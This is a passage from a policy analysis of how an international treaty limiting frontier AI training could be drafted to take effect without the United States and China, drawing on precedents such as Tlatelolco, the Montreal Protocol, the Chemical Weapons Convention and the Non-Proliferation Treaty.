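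The population requirement is much harder to meet, because the group has less than half the people it needs. Adding Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria would bring it to about 18 per cent of world population, which is still too low. Adding India instead would bring it to about 27 per cent. The EU and India alone could meet both requirements, with about 21 per cent of world GDP and 23 per cent of world population.

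India would not have a formal veto, since countries other than India, the United States and China have about 60 per cent of the world's people. But a coalition without India would need several large developing countries to agree at about the same time. India could therefore seek large concessions in return for ratifying, much as Russia did with the Kyoto Protocol.

A coalition that included both rich and developing countries from the start would find the GDP and population conditions about equally hard to meet. The G20 has about 85 per cent of world GDP and two-thirds of the population, according to the Stimson Center's *G20 and Global Governance Innovation E Consultation Synthesis Report* (2026). Without the United States and China, it would still have about 43 per cent of GDP and 45 per cent of the population. Members with half of that remaining GDP and population would satisfy both conditions.

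The table makes the coalition look stronger than it is because it counts the EU as a single member. Each EU member state would almost certainly have to ratify a treaty that could commit its parties to sanctions, and perhaps to force. If Germany stayed out, the EU's share of GDP would drop by about a quarter.

The test also doesn't measure what the treaty regulates. A coalition could reach 20 per cent on both counts without Taiwan or the Netherlands, even though the treaty's trade restrictions would depend heavily on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines.

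### Would Washington yield?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, doubts that any number would be enough. He argues that no American government would let other countries dictate what it does on AI, because the subject is too polarised and defying foreigners is too easy a political win at home. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to behave very differently. He praises the Conjecture and ControlAI paper for being honest about how much pressure would be necessary, but calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps". He thinks that any member could gain a great deal by deserting the others, and that countries with such different politics would never agree to the plan.

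Leicht adds that the attempt itself does damage. When campaigners announce that they want treaties to constrain the United States from outside, American politicians become more hostile even to agreements that would have constrained it quietly. Middle-power governments, short of money and worried about their own standing, also come to distrust advisers who ask them to use their influence for a global mission. He would have those advisers work on protecting their own countries from AI misuse and economic decline.

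Leicht is probably right that trade pressure from countries with 20 per cent of the world economy would not make the United States accept a cap on training. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but thinks that using it would be economic suicide. His argument is weaker against a treaty that regulates only what happens on its members' own territory. Such a treaty could work without American agreement, although it would do less about American training runs.

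Readers of the proposal raised two related worries online, the first about timing. If American or Chinese leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance to build it first. Amadori, who co-wrote the proposal, called this worry reasonable and said it was why the plan includes harsher measures, such as the right of self-defence. He would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never had to use its penalties. In worse cases, he hoped economic measures would at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a military deterrent.

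That reply accepts a great deal of danger, and delay before entry into force would add to it. Five of the seven treaties with headcount thresholds compared earlier took more than two years after adoption to enter into force. If an AI treaty took as long, a two-year window could close before any penalty was available.

The second worry is that the United States could press coalition members one at a time, using tariffs or security guarantees, until leaving early looked attractive. Amadori conceded the point and said that the first version of the proposal had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that deserted. He thought the plan ultimately needs governments that truly believe superintelligence could end their countries' existence, because shallower motives would give way easily under pressure.

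Heavy penalties for leaving can discourage governments from joining, since they read the exit clause before they ratify. The 20 per cent threshold also protects members from pressure less than it seems to. It postpones their duties until the group is large, but each ratification is public from the day of deposit. Before the treaty entered into force, Washington could pressure the first few countries that had ratified, and no other country would be obliged to help them. The drafters could partly fix this by letting governments deposit their ratifications together on an agreed day, or by having those that had ratified provisionally apply the treaty's provisions on mutual economic support.

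### Two ratifications, and a treaty with a time limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft written at Conjecture, would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations. Any state could sign it. Its threshold for entry into force is far lower, at two ratifications, and it would take effect sixty days after the second. States that missed the signature period could accede without an invitation, and each would be bound thirty days after depositing its instrument of accession.

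None of the other texts discussed here would be easier for the United States and China to join. If they were the first two to ratify, the clause would work very well. But two countries with no AI industry could also bring the cap into force, so a government would learn almost nothing from its entry into force about who else will stop. The threshold of 20 per cent is clearly better on this point.

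Miotti's draft also relies on the superpowers more than its entry clause suggests. Parties must report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The cap has no end date. An international agency could lift it after finding compelling evidence that people can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely, but the parties would first have to negotiate the agency's creation.

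Finke (2026) discusses how such a treaty might end in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He surveyed eight agreements or groups of agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because its purpose had been achieved. For AI, he recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end.

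The texts also treat departing members very differently.

| Text | To take effect | To join later | To leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Five signatories, three of them Council members | Outsiders to the talks need an invitation and every party's consent | About three months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues | No clause | No clause | 12 months' notice, and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters |
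| Miotti | Any two states | Open to all | Six months' notice, with reasons |
| Finke | Assumes that NATO members and China sign | Expects pressure on others to sign | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

Scher and colleagues penalize withdrawal heavily because one country that raced ahead could undo the treaty for everyone. A country that withdrew would have to give up its AI hardware, and it would remain open to sabotage or attack if it resumed dangerous work. This gives a superpower that is unsure about joining a strong reason to stay out.

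Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short, since only about 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites had a shorter one. He would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

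His scenario assumes that the United States and China are both members. If both stay out, the event meant to justify withdrawal will already have happened when the treaty enters into force, so any member could give notice in the treaty's first week. The drafters would need a narrower trigger for withdrawal, such as a non-party's training run above a stated size.

General treaty law would not help much either. Finke suggests that a non-party's progress could count as a "fundamental change of circumstances" under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which can release a state from a treaty. But that article applies only to changes the parties did not foresee, and this treaty's members would have known from the start that the leading developers were outside it.

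## Keeping an AI treaty in operation while the United States and China are outside

The AI treaties drafted so far either depend on the superpowers or require very little of anyone. Drafters in other fields have often had to start without a state they needed. Some let each government waive the conditions for entry into force. Others arranged for states to apply a treaty before it was in force, gave its duties different starting dates, or restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A single AI treaty could use all of these clauses.

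### Conditions that a state can waive

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. The amended text is in OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002); OPANAL is the agency that runs the treaty. Under Article 29 (originally Article 28), it enters into force once:

- every eligible state in the region has ratified it;
- every outside country with territories in the region has ratified a protocol extending the ban to them;
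- every nuclear power has ratified another protocol, promising to respect the zone and not to use nuclear weapons against its members;
- the International Atomic Energy Agency has concluded inspection agreements with the members.

These conditions gave a veto to Cuba, France and China, among others. But under the same article, each signatory may waive them, "wholly or in part", by a declaration when it ratifies or later. For a state that waives them all, the treaty takes effect on the day it deposits the declaration. Once eleven states had done this, Mexico, the depositary, had to call a meeting to set up the agency.

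Mexico ratified and waived the conditions in September 1967, and for seven months it was the only state bound by the treaty. Barbados became the eleventh state bound on 25 April 1969, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* gives as the date of entry into force. The region therefore had a working treaty after 26 months, even though it did not bind Chile, Cuba, or the region's two most advanced nuclear states, Argentina and Brazil.

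| State | Signed | Ratified | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | September 1967 | January 1994 | January 1994 |
| Brazil | May 1967 | January 1968 | May 1994 |
| Chile | February 1967 | October 1974 | January 1994 |
| Cuba | March 1995 | October 2002 | October 2002 |

Brazil and Chile ratified early but did not waive the conditions, so they could point to their ratifications while the treaty did not bind them, Brazil for 26 years and Chile for 19.

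Relations between Argentina and Brazil improved after both returned to civilian government in the 1980s. They set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material, and signed an agreement with that agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) before they joined Tlatelolco. In August 1992 the treaty's members changed its inspection rules so that only the IAEA could carry out special inspections, and nobody who received a member's reports could pass them to outsiders without that member's consent. OPANAL's *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995) says that these amendments enabled Argentina, Brazil and Chile to join. France had ratified the protocol for its territories two days before the vote on the amendments, so the main condition the three countries still had to waive was Cuba's membership.

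Cuba had long linked its refusal to join the Tlatelolco Treaty to its quarrel with the United States, including over the American base at Guantánamo Bay. In 2000, Cuba was the only one of the region's 33 states that was not a full party (United Nations 2000). It ratified two years later, and NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty* lists all 33 states as parties.

Without the waiver, the treaty could not have taken effect before 2002. The waiver let the other states build an institution, OPANAL, which could later adjust its rules to suit the latecomers, though it did not persuade Argentina or Brazil to give up their nuclear options. *El Tratado de Tlatelolco*, a study in a Mexican foreign ministry journal, also credits OPANAL's presence with making the norm against nuclear weapons more legitimate in the region.

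The treaty has a loophole that an AI treaty should not copy. A state must give three months' notice to leave, but a transitional article lets it cancel its waiver of the entry-into-force conditions with effect from the day it gives notice. While any of those conditions remained unmet, a member could therefore have freed itself from the treaty the same day.

In an AI treaty the clause might read:

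> This treaty enters into force when the United States and China have both ratified it. Any other signatory may waive this condition by depositing a declaration, and the treaty binds that signatory from the day of deposit. When fifteen states have made such declarations, the depositary shall convene the first meeting of the parties. A state may cancel its declaration on twelve months' notice.

This wording makes clear that the treaty is meant for both superpowers but gives neither a veto. A cautious government could ratify without the waiver, as a promise to be bound once both superpowers are. It could also do what Brazil did and take credit for ratifying without being bound, so the depositary should publish separate lists of states that have ratified and states that are bound. Tlatelolco also allows partial waivers. Under one, Japan, for example, could waive the requirement that the United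 States ratify but still wait for China. Full waivers are simpler, because partial ones would bind governments on different dates, depending on whose ratification each was waiting for.

### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows states to apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally before it enters into force. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains the practice in its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties, with commentaries thereto* (2021). The treaty can provide for this, or states can agree to it separately, for instance by a conference resolution. Provisional application can start on signature, on a fixed date or when a state notifies the depositary.

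Provisional application creates legal obligations, and a state that breaches them is responsible under international law. But unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state can end provisional application simply by notifying the other states that it does not intend to become a party. The International Law Commission considered adopting the notice period for ordinary treaty withdrawal but decided against it.

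Provisional application worked well for the European Court of Human Rights, which by 2009 had a backlog of more than 100,000 cases. Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights was designed to let a single judge reject hopeless applications and three judges decide routine ones. Every party to the Convention had to ratify it, and for more than three years only Russia had not. In May 2009 the parties agreed in Madrid that any state could accept these procedures provisionally for cases against itself. The International Law Commission lists ten states that did so, including Germany and the United Kingdom. Russia ratified in February 2010, after receiving assurances about the role of Russian judges, and the protocol entered into force that June.

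The Madrid arrangement suited a reform that could work one country at a time. A single judge could reject a weak case against Germany whatever Russia did. Sharing reports of AI incidents is similar, since Canada and Japan can exchange them without other countries taking part. A cap on training runs is different because its effect depends on which other countries accept it.

A state cannot normally use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty that it applies provisionally, but a treaty can make an exception. The Energy Charter Treaty required provisional application only where it was consistent with a signatory's constitution, laws and regulations. Russia signed that treaty in 1994 and never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia argued that its own law did not allow such claims to go to arbitration.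 A Dutch court agreed in 2016, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2020. An AI treaty could avoid such long disputes by requiring each government to list, when it signs, the articles that its law allows it to apply provisionally.

Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally without ratifying it. The United States did this with the 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining until 1998, and has still not ratified it. An American president could perhaps apply parts of an AI treaty in the same way without waiting for 67 senators to approve it, but a successor could end the arrangement by written notice.

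Provisional application would mainly let the willing states cover the gap between signature and entry into force, which lasted 17 to 47 months for the headcount treaties compared earlier. The Arms Trade Treaty is a good model because it lets each state choose provisional application by declaration. An AI treaty could allow this for incident reports, shared testing and mutual support against foreign pressure, and require states to give six months' notice before ending it.

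### Sorting duties by how many states they need

Whether a duty should start at once depends on what a state gains or loses by performing it while few others do. In the cost-benefit model described earlier, 18 smaller states gained from sharing incident reports but lost from capping their own training.

| Group | Duties | With few members |
|---|---|---|
| A | Incident reports, shared testing, a technical secretariat, rules for government purchases | Useful from the start |
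| B | Conditions for selling AI models in members' markets | Developers may ignore a small market |
| C | Limits on training | Costly, with little gain in safety |

The duties in group A are worth performing even if few countries join. If a model helps an attacker break into a Korean hospital's records, a report from Korea could help Canada protect its hospitals within days. Testing a new model is expensive, but several governments can use the same results. A secretariat can train inspectors and write technical standards, much as the nuclear test ban treaty's Preparatory Commission built a monitoring network before that treaty was in force. Purchasing rules need hardly any cooperation, because a government can refuse to buy untested AI for its ministries whatever other governments do.

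Group B depends on the combined size of the members' economies. Suppose a developer must submit test results before selling a model in any member's market. If only Australia required this, the developer might decide that 1.6 per cent of the world economy was not worth the trouble. If the members together made up a fifth of the world economy, the developer would find their markets much harder to give up.

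Group C has to wait until the limits can start for the United States and China on the same day. Judging by the model, smaller states would gain from a cap once one superpower accepted it, but neither superpower is likely to accept a cap while its rival has none.

### A model clause

> (1) This treaty enters into force 90 days after fifteen states have ratified it, including five that run a public institute for testing AI. Part A applies from that day. (2) Part B applies 180 days after the parties' combined share of world GDP reaches 20 per cent. The depositary shall update an official table of GDP shares every year and count each party at its share on the day it ratified. (3) Part C applies 180 days after both the United States and China have become parties. (4) A party may apply Part B or Part C to itself earlier, and may stop on twelve months' notice. (5) If Part B or Part C has not started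 within five years of entry into force, the parties shall meet and may replace its trigger by a three-quarters majority. The new trigger binds only those parties that accept it. (6) If the United States or China leaves after Part C has started, any party may suspend Part C for itself on 30 days' notice.

The requirement for five testing institutes prevents fifteen states with no AI expertise from setting up an agency with nothing to test and no testers. It should be easy to meet, since eight countries besides the United States joined a network of such institutes in 2024. Because any five institutes are enough, no single country can block the treaty from entering into force.

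The trigger for Part B is riskier. In the coalition of rich economies, the European Union has 18 per cent of world GDP and the other five members together have about 12 per cent. If the EU stayed out, those five would need new members with about the combined GDP of India, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia to reach the required 20 per cent, so the EU could demand major concessions for joining. Lowering the threshold to 12 per cent would remove that leverage, but developers could more easily give up a market of that size. Paragraph 4 would partly solve this by letting Japan and Britain apply the sales rules early if the EU hesitated.

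Governments and companies would also act before the limits took effect. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, studied output of CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, in the years before the 1987 treaty restricted them. Countries that expected to cut from a past level had a reason to raise that level first, and the study found strategic behaviour that increased world production. Part C should therefore set its limit as a fixed number of operations. If it required each country to cut a percentage from its recent training, the country that had trained the most would get the highest allowance.

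The 180 days before Part C takes effect would create a similar problem, because a developer could use them to start one last enormous run. The drafters could add a standstill that bars new runs above the limit from the day the second superpower joins. They should also be careful with compensation. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that the ozone fund's payments had led to a rapid build-up of capacity to make the chemicals, because more capacity meant more compensation. If an AI treaty paid countries for data centres they agreed not to build, countries would plan more of them.

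A superpower could also join early for the benefits of Part A, confident that its rival would never trigger Part C. It would see incident reports and help to choose the tests while its companies trained as they liked. This drawback is worth accepting because the superpower would owe incident reports of its own, and only its rival's ratification would then be needed to put it under a cap.

Part C might never start. If the last missing superpower had a 5 per cent chance of joining each year, the chance that it had joined would be about 23 per cent after five years and about 40 per cent after ten. Tlatelolco has a similar trigger. Its zone expands from the members' own territory to a large area of the Atlantic and Pacific only once all four original conditions are met, even if individual states have waived them. That could not happen until Cuba ratified, 35 years after the treaty opened for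 signature.

Paragraph 5 gives the parties more power than the test ban conferences have, since those can urge states to ratify but cannot change the condition for entry into force. The parties might well not use this power, because few governments would choose to cap only themselves if both superpowers were still outside after five years. Part C would then remain an agreed text that the superpowers could accept quickly after a frightening accident, when nobody would have time to negotiate one. But politicians might cite it as proof that they had dealt with dangerous training, so the secretariat should state prominently every year that the limits are not in effect.

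### What the Montreal Protocol did to outsiders

Some treaties, such as the nuclear ban treaty, only tell their members to encourage others to join. Others restrict members' trade with non-parties unless those countries meet the treaty's standards. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023), written for the negotiations on plastic pollution, describes these as the two most common kinds of clause on non-parties. It recommends trade provisions for plastics, to encourage ratification and to stop non-parties from benefiting while members bear the costs.

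The best-known example is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. The original text is in UNEP's *Article 4*, and later amendments made it stricter. The table lists the article's main provisions for CFCs and halons, the first chemicals it covered, with the nearest equivalents for AI.

| Trade with non-parties | What the members did | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chemicals | Banned imports from January 1990 | Buying AI chips |
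| Selling the chemicals | Banned exports from January 1993 | Selling chips or chip-making machines |
| Buying products that contain them, such as refrigerators | Drew up a list that took effect in May 1992, with an import ban to follow within a year | Buying AI services |
| Buying products made with them, such as electronics | Dropped the idea in 1993 as unworkable | Buying software written with AI |

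Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals and could not give new subsidies for exporting it to non-parties. From 1993, chemicals that a country sold to non-parties counted as its own consumption, so exporters had a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join.

A non-party could avoid the import bans by showing the members that it met the treaty's limits. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists a decision on applying this exemption to Colombia.

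South Korea is the strongest evidence that the trade rules worked. Its production of the chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards. The treaty's members threatened to close South Korea's American and European markets to such goods. South Korea joined in 1992, in effect responding to this threat. A year later the members abandoned that particular ban as unenforceable, because traces of the chemicals were often impossible to detect in a finished product.

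The trade rules alone did not persuade every country to join. They were in the treaty from 1987, but apart from Mexico very few developing countries joined until after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs. India and China had made clear that they would join only if they received adequate money. The fund began with $160 million and added $80 million for India and China. By 1997 only 24 countries, with a combined population of about 120 million, were still outside. The OECD concludes that no one can separate the effect of the trade rules from that of the money, the ten-year grace period for developing countries and the arrival of substitutes.

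Offers of trade, like threats, seem to help. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries that had liberalised trade ratified the protocol's amendments faster. This correlation may not be causal, because governments that like trade agreements may also be more willing to sign environmental ones.

An AI treaty without the United States and China would start from a much weaker position than the Montreal Protocol did. The Protocol began with only 46 countries, but they included all the major producers, among them the United States, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Countries that stayed out lost access to the main suppliers and the richest customers. If an AI treaty restricted trade with non-members while the superpowers were outside, its members would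 cut themselves off from the main suppliers. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* reports that some large American chemical companies also had substitutes in development and expected the Protocol's trade restrictions to help them. AI developers have no comparable substitute for large training runs.

### Chips, machines and AI services

A ban on buying chips from non-parties would mostly hurt the members. US companies design most of the chips that European and Japanese data centres use, and the members could not replace those chips.

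Treaty members could gain leverage by restricting exports, because some likely members make things that the superpowers need. The Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips require. If both refused to supply non-parties, they could slow the growth of computing power in the United States and China within a few years. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-parties in a similar way, and the proposal for a coalition of middle powers relies heavily on such controls.

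But the United States and China can retaliate. The Dutch machines depend on light sources built in San Diego, so the United States could stop their production. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In August, he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that regulate or tax American technology companies. In October, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and European carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks.

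A treaty with fifteen members should therefore leave export bans out. It could let the parties add them later by a large majority, and require members to share the losses of any country that faced retaliation. Smuggling would also limit the effect of a ban. Illegal trade in ozone-depleting chemicals was about 20,000 tonnes a year by the late 1990s, when nearly every country had joined the Montreal Protocol, and chips are much easier to hide.

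AI services are the most promising place to start. Part B could apply to the company instead of to its country. An American developer could then sell to members only if it submitted its models for testing and reported serious incidents, whether or not the United States had joined. This would adapt the Montreal Protocol's exemption, which lets a country that meets the standards trade normally without joining. It would give developers a reason to comply before their governments do.

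Members could not control some uses. Once a developer releases a model for public download, members can regulate the companies that offer it as a service but cannot realistically stop every private copy. A rule against goods designed using unapproved models would fail for the same reason as the ban on electronics made with CFCs, because an inspector can't tell from a finished program which model was used to write it.

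### The limits set by trade law

The United States and China both belong to the World Trade Organization, whose main agreement on goods requires members to treat one another's products equally and generally prohibits import and export bans. Similar rules cover services, to the extent that each country has opened its market. Members can depart from these rules when necessary to protect human life or health, if the measures don't discriminate arbitrarily, or to protect essential security interests.

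No country had brought a trade case over the Montreal Protocol when the OECD reviewed it in 1997. The OECD thought a case unlikely because almost every country had joined. It also noted that non-members were exempt from the protocol's trade restrictions if they complied with its rules. An AI treaty could not count on avoiding such a case, because the United States and China, the two largest trading powers, would be outside it.

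Testing rules would be much easier to defend than trade bans. If French and American developers had to pass the same tests before selling in Japan, the United States could not easily claim discrimination. Past trade panels have also asked whether a government could reasonably have used a less restrictive measure. If a government banned all American AI services, a panel would probably find that it could reasonably have required testing instead.

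Trade law may matter less here because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can appeal and keep the ruling from taking effect. The treaty's members can use this to block rulings against them, but it also leaves them with little legal protection against American or Chinese tariffs. They could win a trade case because the treaty was drafted well and still face retaliation.

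### Would developers leave?

There is little evidence for critics' claim that the duties in a treaty without the United States and China would push AI companies out of member countries. The clearest example that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give is Meta's decision to withhold a model from the European Union.

Evidence also suggests that companies will accept considerable regulation to keep their customers. In March 2023 Italy, with about 2 per cent of the world economy, blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI made changes and restored the service within a month. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. These duties were lighter than a cap on training, so they are weak evidence of how companies would respond to one.

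The OECD found very few documented cases of chemical producers moving to escape the Montreal Protocol's rules. It attributes this largely to the protocol's wide membership and trade bans, which left companies with few places to go and few customers to sell to from there. This is only partly encouraging for an AI treaty without the United States, because an AI company could leave Paris for California, where most of the industry is.

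Whether a company could escape the treaty by moving, as critics warn, depends on the duty. Sales rules apply where the customer is, so a company that moved from Paris to California would still have to pass the tests before selling in France. Training limits apply where the data centre is, so a company could avoid them by training in a country outside the treaty. Google DeepMind could do this without moving its staff from London, because its parent company could run the training in an American data centre. The model clause therefore allows sales rules to start without the United States and China, but delays training limits until they join.

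Companies could still stop selling to members, as Meta did with one model. Members' businesses and hospitals would then have to use older or weaker systems, and voters would blame the treaty. That risk is a good reason to keep the first tests cheap and quick, and to delay Part B until the market it covers is too large for most developers to abandon.

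## When major powers later joined treaties they had stayed out of

The training limits in the model clause would not take effect until the United States and China had both joined, which might take many years. Major powers that stayed out of other treaties have sometimes joined later.

| Treaty | In force from | Power that held back | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | China | March 1992 |
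| | | France | August 1992 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | November 1994 | United States | Still outside |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | United States | Four days before it took effect |
| Arms Trade Treaty | December 2014 | China | July 2020 |

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and provides for inspectors to check that countries destroy them. It was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XXI Entry into Force*.

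The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and most people in Washington expected the Senate to approve it easily. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) gives several reasons. Congress had ordered the destruction of the American stockpile in 1985, and the army had begun the work in 1991, so the treaty would mainly oblige other countries to do the same. Ronald Reagan's administration had designed most of the inspection system. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry all supported the treaty.

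Ratification still took more than four years. President Clinton did not push for a vote while his own party controlled the Senate. After the 1994 elections the treaty went through a committee chaired by Jesse Helms, who opposed it. The Senate eventually agreed to vote by 14 September 1996. Three days before the deadline, Bob Dole, Clinton's opponent in the presidential election, came out against the treaty, and the White House withdrew it to avoid a defeat.

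On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention, which meant the treaty would enter into force on 29 April 1997. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) noted that the United States and Russia, the only countries that openly possessed chemical weapons, were not among the 65. The White House had earlier called off a Senate vote on the treaty, but it could not stop the treaty from taking effect without the United States. Madeleine Albright, the new secretary of state, began a public campaign for ratification, and Clinton asked for it in his State of the Union address. On 24 April the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. The United States and China deposited their ratifications the next day, and Russia followed in November.

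Krepon argues that only the fixed date made the White House pay attention and brought the Senate to a vote. He adds that it helped both sides. The closer the date came, the more Clinton would concede, and Trent Lott, the Senate's Republican leader, used this to obtain 28 conditions. Under one of them, no sample that inspectors take in the United States may leave the country. Krepon expected China, Russia and Iran to copy it, which would make cheating harder to prove. (White House staff had offered that condition before Republicans insisted on it.)

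The election had also passed since September, so Republicans no longer had to worry about handing Clinton a victory just before it. That may explain some of their votes, but not why Clinton campaigned for the treaty after neglecting it for four years.

### What a late ratification would have cost

Opponents denied there was any hurry. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (1997) called the 29 April deadline artificial. He had a point in law, because a state that ratified later would still have become a party 30 days after ratifying.

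But if the United States had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention late, it would have missed the parties' first meeting in May 1997, where they were to elect an executive council of 41 states, choose the head of the new inspection agency and settle many of its working rules. A non-party could not vote or stand for the council, and under Article VIII only citizens of parties could work as inspectors. Other governments would have decided how to inspect the US stockpile of chemical weapons, one of the two largest in the world.

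The treaty also limits trade in dangerous chemicals, which it sorts into three lists, or schedules. Parties may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, only to one another, according to the treaty text published by OPCW, the inspection agency. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some industrial uses. Parties have not been allowed to send these to non-parties since 2000, according to *Schedule 2 products*, a guide for exporters from the Belgian regional government of Wallonie. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. A party may sell these to a non-party only if the buyer's government certifies what they are for, who will use them and that nobody will pass them on, under the clause in Acts Online's *Transfers to States not party to this Convention*.

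The drafters had aimed these rules at governments suspected of wanting chemical weapons, but by early 1997 the rules threatened American companies, although the ban on Schedule 2 sales was still three years away. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, cited an industry estimate that staying out could put $600 million of sales a year at risk. In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association put the industry's exports at $60 billion. Both figures come from people campaigning for ratification, and they imply that about 1 per cent of exports was at stake.

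The industry's lobbying helped Republican senators who wanted a business reason to vote yes, and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes. But it can't have been decisive alone, because the trade rules had been in the text since 1993 and the industry already supported the treaty in September 1996, when the White House gave up for lack of votes. The places on the council and in the inspection teams explain the timing better, because only they depended on joining by a particular day, though nobody has shown which argument moved which senator.

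The entry-into-force clause made all of this possible. It required ratification by any 65 states, so Helms's delay threatened to leave out only the United States. If it had required ratification by the United States and Russia, he could have blocked the treaty for every country by keeping it in his committee.

An AI treaty could copy the countdown and the early places on its governing body. These would help with a government that wants to join but keeps putting it off, as Clinton's did. The present American administration rejects the whole idea, so a countdown would not hurry it.

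### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty treats a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while all other parties may not have nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all met the deadline. The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, after the first three and forty other states had ratified it, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. France and China could have joined on the same terms at any time, but they stayed out for 22 years.

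France saw the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as an infringement of its independence. China objected more harshly. In the 1970s it called the treaty a conspiracy by the Americans and Soviets to keep other countries from getting the bomb, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* (2019), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. China also complained that the nuclear powers had not promised to refrain from using their weapons against countries that had none.

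In June 1991 President Mitterrand announced that France would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as part of a wider arms control plan. This left China as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council outside the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991). Two months later China's premier, Li Peng, told the visiting Japanese prime minister that China had decided "in principle" to sign, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reported. He said the purpose was to promote the complete destruction of nuclear weapons. Western governments had been pressing China over its nuclear assistance to developing countries, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991) described the Chinese legislature's approval that December as a major step towards satisfying them. China acceded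 on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August, according to the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

The end of the Cold War was changing many countries' reasons for joining the treaty or staying out at the time. The UK Parliament's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992) lists nine states that joined the treaty between January and early October 1992, five of which had just emerged from the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia.

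The reserved status made joining easier for France and China once they wanted to, since neither had to give up any warheads. But it had been on offer since 1968, so it cannot explain why they waited until 1992. India did not qualify for it, having first tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the cut-off. It could join only by disarming, and has never joined. South Africa joined in July 1991, after dismantling the six bombs it had secretly built.

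China was isolated in 1991 because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already bound the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and France had just promised to join. An AI treaty could put similar pressure on the United States or China only once the other had joined.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess, before approving an export of conventional weapons, whether the buyer is likely to use them for serious human rights violations. China took part in the negotiations but was one of 23 countries that abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the text in April 2013, according to Wu's report on China's later decision to join. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it that year.

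The two countries then changed places. After President Trump announced in April 2019 that he would abandon the treaty, events moved quickly:

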